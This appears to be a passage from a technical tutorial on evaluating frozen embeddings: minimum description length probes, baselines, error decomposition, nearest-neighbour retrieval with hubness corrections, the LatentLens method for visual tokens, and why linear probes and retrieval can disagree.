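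The online code solves this by letting both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both train a probe on these, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j \ge 2} \, \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid z_i)},$$

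where $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$ and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the earlier blocks. Voita and Titov retrained at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time, up to the full dataset.

Suppose two encoders, A and B, each embed the same 800 pictures, half of them of swans. Linear probes trained on all 800 score 95% on test pictures for both encoders, but the probe for B needs more examples to get there:

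| Labels sent | Examples the probe has trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Bits for block, A | Bits for block, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | | | 250 | 390 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. Using A's embeddings reduces this by 550 bits and using B's reduces it by 410, a difference that does not show up in the final accuracies.

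Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. The probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of the ten probe sizes tested, while the code was always shorter for the real task. Code length also varied less across random seeds. The accuracies of ELMo's two contextual layers were so close that their order changed with the seed, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

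A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes unnecessary units during training. On the first contextual layer, it reduced the probe's second hidden layer to 35 units for the real tags and 260 for the random ones. It led to the same conclusions as the online code, which is easier to implement because it only requires training an ordinary probe about ten times.

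A code length depends on the number of examples, the block sizes and the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only when these are the same. Faults in the data also affect code length. For example, if embeddings reveal the speaker and every speaker appears in every block, the code for handedness will be short because the probe can learn each speaker's handedness.

### Baselines

None of these measures makes a score meaningful by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions, summarises the prevailing view that probe accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a declared control. Its method requires both a task with randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. For the swan probe, the surface classifier might use only a picture's average colour.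 If it scored 90%, the probe's 97% would be much less impressive.

The result can depend on which baseline the researcher picks. For Turkish parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT was slightly behind fastText, but 17.1% ahead of a weaker baseline that learned a vector for each word from the probe's own training data. An upper reference point, which Belinkov calls a skyline, also helps. One way to get it is to train a dedicated model on the original inputs, without the frozen encoder. A probe score of 90% is close to perfect if the dedicated model reaches 91%.

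Probing an encoder with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture. Such encoders often do well, probably because untrained layers preserve much of the input and mix it in nonlinear ways that a probe can exploit. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, against 96.6% with ELMo's second layer. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found the same with data from particle detectors, where probes on untrained encoders far outperformed a naive classifier. Description length separates trained from random encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In one of Voita and Titov's comparisons, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random upper layers, while the description lengths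 were 192 and 294 kilobits.

The probe on the baseline should be tuned in the same way as the probe on the encoder under study. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared the image encoder DINOv3 with a randomly initialised copy. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the probe explained 88% of the variance in its target from the trained features and 33% from the random ones. With the penalty tuned by cross-validation, the figures were 91% and 66%. The fixed penalty had constrained the probe on the random features much more, because those features varied far less than the trained ones. Without tuning, the advantage from training would have appeared to be 55 percentage points instead of 25.

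Hand-designed features can be an even harder test. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (November 2026), Chen examined seven encoders that turn the tracked movements of mice, flies or humans into embeddings. The baseline trains no neural network. It takes the positions and velocities of body parts, measured relative to the animal's body, and adds a few numbers about its nearest neighbours. It then summarises these over windows from half a second to the whole clip and compresses them to the size each benchmark allows.

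With a linear classifier and all the labels, this recipe scored 79.7 on CalMS21, a benchmark of social behaviour in pairs of mice, compared with 75.9 for the encoder hBehaveMAE and 56.6 for the encoder BAMS. The recipe also beat hBehaveMAE on the three other benchmarks where Chen ran it. With all the labels, only HiDRA, which was built for pairs of mice, beat the recipe. HiDRA scored 83.2 on CalMS21 but 7.3 points below the recipe on groups of three mice. When labels were very scarce, pretrained encoders sometimes scored higher than the recipe.

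Chen's controls also show a strong readout doing an encoder's work. Besides the linear classifier, Chen used a temporal head, a small trained network that reads the embeddings from one second before to one second after each moment. These are the CalMS21 scores for encoders with random and with trained weights:

| Encoder | Readout | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMS | Linear | 45.9–49.8 | 55.2–56.6 |
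| BAMS | Temporal head | 83.5–84.3 | 82.9–83.4 |
| hBehaveMAE | Linear | 58.6 | 74.8 |
| hBehaveMAE | Temporal head | 65.8 | 79.7 |

With the temporal head, BAMS scores about 83 whether trained or untrained, so that score doesn't show what its training achieved. Training improves hBehaveMAE's score with both readouts. The choice of readout can also change which model ranks higher. On Shot7M2, a benchmark of simulated basketball movements, the recipe leads hBehaveMAE by 1.4 points with a linear classifier but trails it by 3.7 with a one-hidden-layer probe.

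The recipe needs no training but relies on a good deal of human knowledge. Measuring positions relative to the animal's body added 20.7 points on CalMS21. Giving some encoders the same kind of input narrowed certain gaps, but none of those encoders overtook the recipe. People know which measurements matter for a mouse's movements, but a comparably simple recipe would be unlikely to match a modern encoder on photographs.

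### Where the errors come from

A low score may be the fault of the encoder, the probe or the amount of labelled data. Dubois and colleagues split the error of a linear probe into four parts to find out which. Their method uses four error rates, which a researcher can measure without training another self-supervised encoder:

1. $R_1$ is the training error of a network with the same architecture that someone has trained with labels.
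2. $R_2$ is the error of a probe on its own training pictures.
3. $R_3$ is the error of a probe on pictures that the encoder saw during its training but the probe did not.
4. $R_4$ is the ordinary test error, on pictures that neither has seen.

The total error is then

$$R_4 = \underbrace{R_1}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(R_2 - R_1)}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(R_3 - R_2)}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{(R_4 - R_3)}_{\text{encoder generalisation}} .$$

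Approximation error means the architecture cannot do the task at all. Usability error means a linear probe cannot separate the classes using the embeddings, even on the labelled pictures it was trained on. Probe generalisation error comes from having too few labelled pictures, and encoder generalisation error comes from having too few unlabelled ones.

Dubois and colleagues applied this to 169 image encoders on ImageNet. Here are three of them, with errors in percentage points:

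| Encoder | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 1.0 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 34.0 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16, last layer) | 1.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 |

MAE's main problem is usability, so training the same linear probe on more labels would leave most of its error. A different layer or a stronger probe is more promising, and attentive probes recover much of the lost accuracy. By contrast, a linear probe on DINO with a ResNet-50 fits its training pictures almost perfectly but gets a fifth of new ones wrong. More labels or fewer coordinates might reduce that error.

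Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. An encoder that gave every picture the same vector would have a very high usability error but no generalisation error, because its probe would be equally bad on old and new pictures. If an encoder instead gave every picture its own coordinate, a probe could classify all the training pictures correctly but would not generalise to new ones. Longer embeddings move an encoder towards this second extreme. Cutting the embedding of an encoder called MUGS from 1,536 numbers to 384 lowered accuracy only from 77.3% to 77.0% when the probe was trained with all the labels, and raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labelled pictures per class. Across the 169 encoders, usability was once the largest source of error, but probe generalisation has since overtaken it.

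Usability error depends on the probe family as well as the encoder. It measures how well the embeddings suit linear probes, and a different family would give a different figure. The estimates also require the probe's training pictures to come from the encoder's own training data, which many researchers don't have. They can still compare training error with test error. More labels will hardly help if the swan probe is wrong on 12% of its training pictures and 13% of the test pictures, but they probably will if it is wrong on 2% and 13%. This comparison needs many more training pictures than the embedding has coordinates, because with fewer, a weakly regularised probe can fit its training pictures perfectly whatever the encoder.

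## Retrieving neighbours from a labelled reference set

A nearest-neighbour search involves no training, so the readout itself learns nothing. To label the swan photograph, the researcher embeds it and the labelled reference set with the same encoder, layer and pooling, because vectors produced in different ways are generally not comparable. She then chooses a measure of closeness and a number of neighbours, $k$, and assigns a label by a vote among the labels of the $k$ nearest pictures.

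The most common measure is cosine similarity, $\cos(z, r) = z \cdot r / (\lVert z \rVert \lVert r \rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a plain vote, every neighbour counts the same. De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, evaluated their image encoders with such a vote. A weighted vote gives closer neighbours more influence. A neighbour with similarity $s_i$ gets the weight

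$$w_i = \exp(s_i / \tau),$$

and the label with the largest total weight wins. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Lowe and colleagues used 0.07, at which an extra 0.16 of similarity makes a neighbour count about ten times as much.

Suppose $k$ is 5 and the photograph's nearest neighbours are two swans and three ducks:

| Neighbour | Similarity | Plain vote | Weight at $\tau = 0.07$, relative to the nearest |
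|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Swan | 0.79 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Duck | 0.70 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Duck | 0.69 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Duck | 0.68 | 1 | 0.18 |

A plain vote gives "duck" by 3 to 2. The weighted vote gives "swan" by about 1.87 to 0.63.

The swans' 75% share of the weight is not the probability that the photograph shows a swan, because it depends on the temperature and on $k$. At temperatures above about 0.26, the ducks would outweigh the swans. With a much larger $k$, about 90 more ducks at a similarity of 0.50 would be enough to outweigh them, although each has only 1.4% of the nearest swan's weight.

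A small $k$ can let one mislabelled or unusual picture decide the vote, while a large $k$ includes many pictures that hardly resemble the photograph. De Plaen and colleagues tried 10 and 20 neighbours and reported the better result, while Lowe and colleagues tried values from 1 to 500 and reported the best. Choosing $k$ on the test pictures inflates the score, as choosing a layer on them does, though the effect is tiny with two options and a large test set. A researcher without a separate validation set can classify each reference picture using the others and keep the $k$ that gets the most right. For each picture, she should also leave out its near-duplicates and other pictures from the same source, or $k = 1$ will look better than it is.

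### What retrieval assumes

Retrieval requires no training, but its settings still have to be chosen. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) recommends it as a good diagnostic of raw feature quality because it has no learnable parameters, and *Less Is More* calls it a "more direct evaluation" than linear probing. For each task, though, *Less Is More* uses labelled validation data to choose among 20 or 30 combinations of five values of $k$, two distances, and two or three ways of forming an image's embedding.

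The choice of which vectors to compare can greatly affect accuracy. Lowe and colleagues used nearest-neighbour retrieval to classify ImageNet images with a small DINO encoder, and got 74.6% right when they compared CLS tokens but only 43.8% when they compared averaged patch vectors. The gap was smaller with linear probes, which got 76.1% right on CLS tokens and 62.4% on averaged patch vectors.

Any search assumes that the chosen distance reflects the property in question. For a query at $(1, 1)$ and reference vectors at $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$, the nearest neighbour is $(3, 3)$ by cosine similarity (1.00 against 0.71) but $(1, 0)$ by Euclidean distance (1.0 against 2.8). If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2 - 2\cos(z, r)$, so both measures give the same neighbours. Joint-embedding training gives some reason to trust distances between the projector's vectors, but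 researchers usually search among the backbone's vectors. A masked autoencoder's loss doesn't involve distances between pictures. With any encoder, a property that a probe reads easily may hardly affect the distances.

The reference set also has to include examples of the correct class. If it has geese, ducks and boats but no swans, the search still returns $k$ neighbours for a photograph of a swan and may label it "goose", even if the encoder separates swans from geese perfectly. The absence of swans from the results is evidence about the embedding only if the reference set contains swans. The examples of each class also need to be varied. If every swan in the reference set is on water, a photograph of a swan on grass may be closer to geese on grass than to the swans on water.

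The researcher can catch some of these gaps by checking how similar the nearest neighbour is. Suppose that 95% of held-out pictures from classes in the reference set have a neighbour with a similarity above 0.6, but the new photograph's best match has a similarity of only 0.45. She should then report that nothing in the set is close instead of giving a label.

Even with good coverage, retrieval can return only the labels and examples in its reference set. If the pictures are labelled by species, every search returns a species, whatever else the embeddings contain. If the same pictures are labelled by photographer, every search returns a photographer's name, even if the embeddings contain no information about photographers. A returned label is therefore little evidence of what the embeddings contain until the method has done better than guessing on test pictures. The robustness index is based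 on comparing the same neighbours on several sets of labels to see which property they share most often.

Voting also assumes that pictures with nearby embeddings usually have the same label. Suppose a proportion $\eta$ of the pictures in the photograph's immediate surroundings show swans, and the reference set is dense enough for the nearest neighbour to come from those surroundings. The photograph and its neighbour then have different labels with probability $2\eta(1 - \eta)$. For $\eta = 0.9$ this is 18%, compared with an error of 10% for the best possible classifier on these embeddings. Under these conditions, the error of a search with one neighbour is at most twice the best possible error. But the conditions fail for a label such as "odd number of birds", because pictures of six and seven swans probably have very similar embeddings and opposite labels.

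### Class imbalance, hubs and dominant coordinates

Common classes have an advantage in a vote. Suppose the reference set has 950 ducks and 50 swans. If the embeddings contained no information about species, 20 neighbours would include 19 ducks on average, and the vote would nearly always give "duck", whatever the picture showed. A very rare class may be unable to win. With only five swans in the set and $k = 20$, swans can get at most five of the 20 votes.

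One remedy is to divide each class's votes by the number of reference images in that class. If the ten nearest neighbours are three swans and seven ducks, the swans get $3/50 = 0.06$ and the ducks $7/950 \approx 0.007$, so "swan" wins. This makes sense because 6% of the swans are close to the photograph, compared with less than 1% of the ducks. But each swan now counts as much as 19 ducks, so one duck mislabelled as a swan can outvote nine correctly labelled ducks. The correction is useful for testing whether the embeddings separate the classes, but it can increase the total number of errors if new pictures are as unbalanced as the reference set.

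A different bias comes from hubs, which are points among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for finding and reducing hubs, warns that they can spread their class labels too widely. It also describes antihubs, which are not among any point's nearest neighbours, so their labels have no influence. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often several systems returned each video for text descriptions. Every system returned a few videos extremely often and others never, and large-scale pretraining did not solve the problem.

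Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. Put the centre at the origin and draw a query $x$ at random. Its expected squared distance from a reference point $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2,$$

because the remaining term, $-2\,x \cdot r$, averages to zero. The closer $r$ is to the centre, the closer it is to queries on average. In two dimensions this hardly matters, since most queries have some reference point right beside them. In hundreds of dimensions most points are about equally far away, and a small average advantage can decide which is nearest. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) notes that the bias grows with the number of dimensions.

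To check for hubs, the researcher counts how often each reference picture appears in the neighbour lists of many queries. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of embeddings of words that describe piano performances, summarised such counts by their skewness and their Robin Hood index. Skewness is high if a few items appear far more often than the rest. The Robin Hood index is the percentage of places in the lists that would have to be reassigned for all items to appear equally often. Suppose 100 pictures fill 1,000 places, with ten hubs appearing 55 times each and the other 90 pictures five times each. An equal share would be ten places, so each hub has 45 too many, and the index is $450/1{,}000$, or 45%.

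Some remedies change the embeddings. For vectors of length 1, a picture's average cosine similarity to the whole set equals its dot product with the set's mean vector, so pictures whose embeddings point in the direction of the mean tend to be retrieved more often. Centring, which subtracts the mean vector from every embedding, removes most of this advantage. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tests a stronger version on text embeddings. This version forces each coordinate into a standard normal distribution and then scales every vector to length 1.

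Other remedies change the distances. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses mutual proximity, which for two items $x$ and $t$ is the share of all items that are farther from $x$ than $t$ is and also farther from $t$ than $x$ is. Suppose a hub is the nearest of 1,000 pictures to the swan photograph, but 600 of the pictures are closer to the hub than the photograph is. The mutual proximity of the hub and the photograph is at most 0.4. Another picture is second nearest to the photograph, and the photograph is its fifth nearest. Their mutual proximity is above 0.99, so this picture moves ahead of the hub.

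No correction for hubs works in every setting. In the Sentence-BERT experiments, mutual proximity still left some large hubs in a collection of newsgroup posts. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling distances works better than centring when the query and the stored items are of different kinds, such as text and video. In the piano study, a correction set for neighbourhoods of eight reduced precision in shorter lists. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely asked whether hubs are always harmful. A common word may be a hub among a language model's predictions because it is often the right next word. Researchers should therefore check on labelled validation data that a correction helps.

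A few coordinates with large values can also dominate cosine similarity. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. One is 10 for bright pictures and 2 for dark ones, another is 1 for swans and 0 for ducks, and the last is 0 for swans and 1 for ducks. Half the pictures are bright and half show swans. A bright swan then has these similarities:

| Compared with | Raw vectors | Cosine | Standardised vectors | Cosine |
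|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright duck | $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ | 0.99 | $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$ | −0.33 |
| Dark swan | $(10,1,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$ | 0.93 | $(1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,-1)$ | 0.33 |

With the raw vectors, brightness determines which picture is nearest, although two of the three coordinates are about species. Standardising the coordinates reverses the order, but it also gives a coordinate that contains only slight noise as much influence as any other. With a real encoder, the researcher can remove the few largest coordinates and repeat the search. If most of the neighbours change, those coordinates were determining the result.

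### Searching patch by patch

Retrieval can also show where something is in a picture, if the reference set consists of patches. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* uses training pictures whose regions people have labelled by hand, and stores the embedding of each patch with one label. It then labels each patch of a new picture by a weighted vote among its 30 nearest stored patches, at a temperature of 0.07. Lowe and colleagues instead keep the label of every pixel. They give each pixel of a new patch the most common label at the same position in its nearest stored patches, so a boundary, such as the one between a swan and water, can run through a patch.

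Lowe and colleagues used patch retrieval and a trained linear readout to compare eleven variants of their training targets on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with marked regions. Retrieval scored 3.6 to 5.7 points lower on each variant, measured by overlap with the correct regions, but ranked the variants in nearly the same order.

The main drawback of retrieval is the memory needed to store the reference set, whereas a linear readout only has to store its weights. ADE20K has about 20,000 training pictures, which become nearly four million stored patches, each with an embedding and 256 pixel labels. Lowe and colleagues needed up to 80 GB of memory for their small encoders, 160 GB for the medium ones and 240 GB for the large ones. They left out retrieval on COCO-Stuff, which has about six times as many training pictures, because the reference set didn't fit in their machines' memory.

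### LatentLens: describing visual tokens in words

The reference set can also consist of text, even when the vectors under study come from an image. This is possible in vision-language models, which feed an image encoder's output into a language model. A small trained network called the connector turns the encoder's patch vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then updates these tokens layer by layer, along with the vectors for any words in the prompt.

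Two older methods describe a visual token by the best-matching entries in the model's vocabulary of words and word fragments. The embedding lens compares the token with the fixed vectors that represent these entries at the model's input. The logit lens multiplies the token by the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to predict the next word. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) prefers the embedding lens, because the logit lens can't show whether a meaning was already in the visual token at the input or the language model added it. Both methods use a reference set of vocabulary entries without context.

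In February 2026, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues introduced *LatentLens*, which uses words in context instead. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer. LatentLens compares a visual token with all the stored vectors by cosine similarity and returns the nearest words with their phrases. For a patch showing a church tower, one result was "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. Building the reference set took about 13 hours and 26 GB of storage, and a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

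The method needs no labels for the visual tokens. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) applies LatentLens to speech models and also trains linear probes to identify the spoken word. By contrast, these probes needed five million positions in speech recordings already matched to words.

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. They built nine by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders and training only the connector, on image captions. The other six were existing models. The researchers gave GPT-5 an image with one region marked and the five words nearest to that region's visual token. They counted the token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one word to be related to the image. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with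 the logit lens. The logit lens did best in late layers, which are close to the output its matrix was trained for. For the model combining the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 with the language model LLaMA3, the figures were 77.4% with LatentLens and 7.2% with the logit lens.

This is partly because visual tokens resemble words the model has already processed. Even at the input, their nearest neighbours mostly came from the language model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The embedding lens's reference set doesn't include vectors from those layers.

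The 68% figure is generous, because a visual token counts as interpretable if one word in five is related to the image, even if that word describes something elsewhere in it. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because about 12% of visual tokens were interpretable after 100 steps of training one connector, compared with 71% at the end. The choice of text probably helps too, since the stored phrases all describe images and a random word from them is more likely to fit a picture than a random vocabulary entry. Restricting the embedding lens to words from these phrases would show how much of the advantage comes from context.

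The descriptions also depend on the connector, so they aren't a direct readout of the image encoder. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points from 72.3%. The remaining interpretable tokens matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Replacing the usual connector with a single linear map, still trained on captions, changed the original share by only 0.2 points. Individual neighbours were less stable than this share, as training with a different random seed changed about half of the five nearest words.

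A much smaller reference set gave similar percentages. Across three model pairs, 71.6% of visual tokens were interpretable with all the stored vectors, 72.5% with a random 10% of them, 67.3% with 1% and 58.4% with 0.1%. A 1% sample takes up about 250 MB. But a token counts as interpretable if some word fits, and Krojer and colleagues note that a smaller set makes the descriptions less precise. The test also does not show how well the method would work on images unlike those the phrases describe, such as specialised scientific images.

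Hubs were a serious problem in some existing models. LatentLens averaged only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. After they standardised each coordinate separately for visual tokens and text, interpretability stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers in the three worst-affected models. Dominant coordinates were probably not the cause. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign of such coordinates in the nine models with newly trained connectors, where the longest visual tokens had large values in all coordinates.

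These hubs complicate a later comparison in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, by Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026). They identified the parts of a vision-language model that it uses to read printed words in images, combined their weights into one matrix, and applied this matrix to visual tokens before the logit lens. On the same GPT-5 test with four models, this "verbalization lens" scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other three. However, the comparison used LatentLens without the later correction for hubs. LLaVA-NeXT-34B is one of the models that the correction helped, so the gap may be much smaller with it. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Krojer worked on both methods.

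## Why a probe and retrieval disagree about the same embedding

A linear probe can ignore most of an embedding, because training can give one informative coordinate a large weight and the others weights near zero. A nearest-neighbour search adds up the differences in every coordinate, relevant or not, without learned weights. This alone can make the two readouts disagree completely.

Suppose an encoder turns each picture into 101 numbers. The first 100 are nuisance coordinates, which vary with things like lighting and background but not with whether the picture shows a swan. They are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The last coordinate is +0.1 for every swan and −0.1 for everything else. The squared distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ is

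$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{100} (a_i - b_i)^2 + (a_{101} - b_{101})^2 .$$

Each nuisance difference has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The sum over 100 coordinates has mean 200 and standard deviation $\sqrt{800} \approx 28$. The last term is 0 if the labels match and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ if they differ, far less than the standard deviation of 28.

With 1,000 reference pictures, half of them swans, the nearest neighbour has the right label about 50.2% of the time. A larger reference set would help in principle, because among pictures that match closely enough on the nuisance coordinates, the 0.04 would determine which is nearest. But reaching even 70% accuracy would take roughly $10^{83}$ pictures.

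A linear probe can also miss a property that the embedding encodes. A probe with a weight of 100 on the last coordinate and 0 on the others makes no errors, and training on 1,000 labelled pictures finds such a probe if nothing penalises large weights. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ on the squared weights, however, accuracy on new pictures is only about 64%. The penalty keeps the useful weight small, while the 100 nuisance weights fit chance patterns in the training data.

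More generally, for $d$ nuisance coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between the classes, the label's contribution to the squared distance, divided by the standard deviation of the rest, is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2 \sqrt{8d}} .$$

This ratio shrinks as $d$ grows. Extra nuisance coordinates add no noise along the direction the probe reads, but the probe needs more labels to find that direction.

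### Rescaling and projecting

Changing the vectors before the search can remove the disagreement. These are approximate results for the same 1,000 reference pictures:

| Vectors searched | Added by a label difference | Standard deviation from nuisance | Nearest neighbour correct | Vote of nearest 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.04 | 28 | 50.2% | 51% |
| Standardised | 4 | 28 | 70% | 94% |
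| Projected onto the probe direction | 0.04 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Standardising multiplies the last coordinate by ten and leaves the others unchanged. A single nearest neighbour is still unreliable, but a vote among many neighbours averages out much of the noise. Standardising works this well only because the property has its own coordinate. In a real embedding, a property usually lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and rescaling each coordinate separately may not make that direction more prominent.

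Projecting onto the probe direction replaces each embedding $z$ with the single number $w \cdot z$. Here all swans get one value and all other pictures get another, so every search succeeds. But the researcher used labels to find $w$, so the search no longer gives independent evidence. It only shows why the probe and retrieval disagree. The property lies along one direction, and differences along the other directions outweigh it when the search uses the whole embedding.

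Principal component analysis (PCA) would not help here, because it keeps the directions with the most variance. The label coordinate has a variance of 0.01, the lowest of the 101 coordinates, so reducing to ten components would discard it.

Retrieval can still recover a property that explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose the label explained 5% of the total variance and the same 100 nuisance coordinates explained the rest. A label difference would then add 21 to the squared distance, and the nearest of 1,000 pictures would have the right label about 99% of the time. Retrieval therefore depends on both the property's share of the variance and the number of directions that share the rest.

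### How training distributes variance

The calculation assumes a property with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, investigated whether training itself produces such properties. Their experiments include the toy network whose easy property explained far more of a layer's variance than its hard one. The network received 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one, and the hard property was whether the sum of four others was odd.

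The network learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one much later. The variance explained by the easy property kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard property was rising fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first, the gap in variance explained between the two properties narrowed but did not close.

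The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, each leaving different intermediate results in the layer. A regression on the final answer alone misses these results, so Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by any pattern of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared under this measure when they trained the hard property first.

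Besides difficulty, a property's frequency and its position in the output can affect how much variance it explains. A property present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. In transformers, properties that the model had to output earlier generally explained more variance than later ones.

There are exceptions. Some image networks with shortcut connections between layers gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour first. This order reversed when the pictures contained three objects and each property had only two values. Simple networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser gave slightly more variance to the hard property.

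Probes can have these biases too. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen representations to predict a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A probe and a search can therefore agree because both rely on the same easy property that correlates with the label.

All these networks were trained on labels and had to compute every property under study. Self-supervised training doesn't require this, so a self-supervised encoder's variance could be distributed even less evenly. This is an inference, so researchers should measure the variance in their own encoders.

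### Thirty personas in three language models

A similar disagreement appears in full-sized language models. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 personas, characters that differ in formality, expertise, emotion and field. Each of three chat models played every persona in four 15-turn conversations on each of five topics, for a total of 600 conversations per model. The researchers recorded the vector at the last position before the model began each reply, then tried to identify the persona from it, using separate conversations for training and testing.

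The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random vector from a given persona scores higher for that persona than a random vector from another persona, averaged over all personas. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Ten nearest neighbours by cosine, full vectors | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
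| Same search in 10 directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Same search in 10 principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The third row is a supervised-subspace test, which extends the projection in the swan example to many classes. A probe for 30 personas has 30 weight vectors. Sun and colleagues used only the training conversations to find the ten directions that best summarise these vectors, then repeated the search after projecting every embedding onto those directions. This closed 59% to 69% of the gap between retrieval and the probe. Projecting onto ten principal components instead made the search slightly worse, and no number of components from 1 to 50 improved it. The improvement therefore came from choosing directions that matter for personas rather than from reducing the number of dimensions.

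The gap between the first two rows is partly an artefact of the measure. At most ten personas can appear among ten neighbours, so at least 20 of the 30 tie at a score of zero, while the probe gives every persona its own score. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, left AUC out of their nearest-neighbour results for a related reason: it would depend heavily on the number of neighbours and the local density of examples. Comparing the three searches with one another is fairer because they all use ten neighbours.

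The probe also used standardised coordinates, while the search on full vectors did not. Sun and colleagues' controls do not include a search over all the standardised coordinates, so it is unclear how much rescaling alone would have helped the search. They did compute the principal components from standardised vectors, so scale is less likely to explain the whole gap.

Several other explanations failed. Subtracting the mean vector changed the neighbours' AUC by less than 0.005, and Euclidean distance gave results within 0.02 of cosine similarity. Removing up to 25 leading principal components did not help either. A few dominant directions are therefore probably not the cause. The pattern looks more like the 100 nuisance coordinates in the swan example, where removing 25 would still leave 75.

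For comparison, the researchers ran 1,000 single sentences with five levels of sentiment through the same models. The probe scored only 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the neighbours. Projecting onto the probe's directions changed the neighbours' AUC by −0.024 for Llama, +0.013 for Qwen and −0.063 for Mistral. For the personas' emotions, the changes were +0.095, +0.130 and +0.154. Both tasks have five classes, so the number of classes does not explain the difference.

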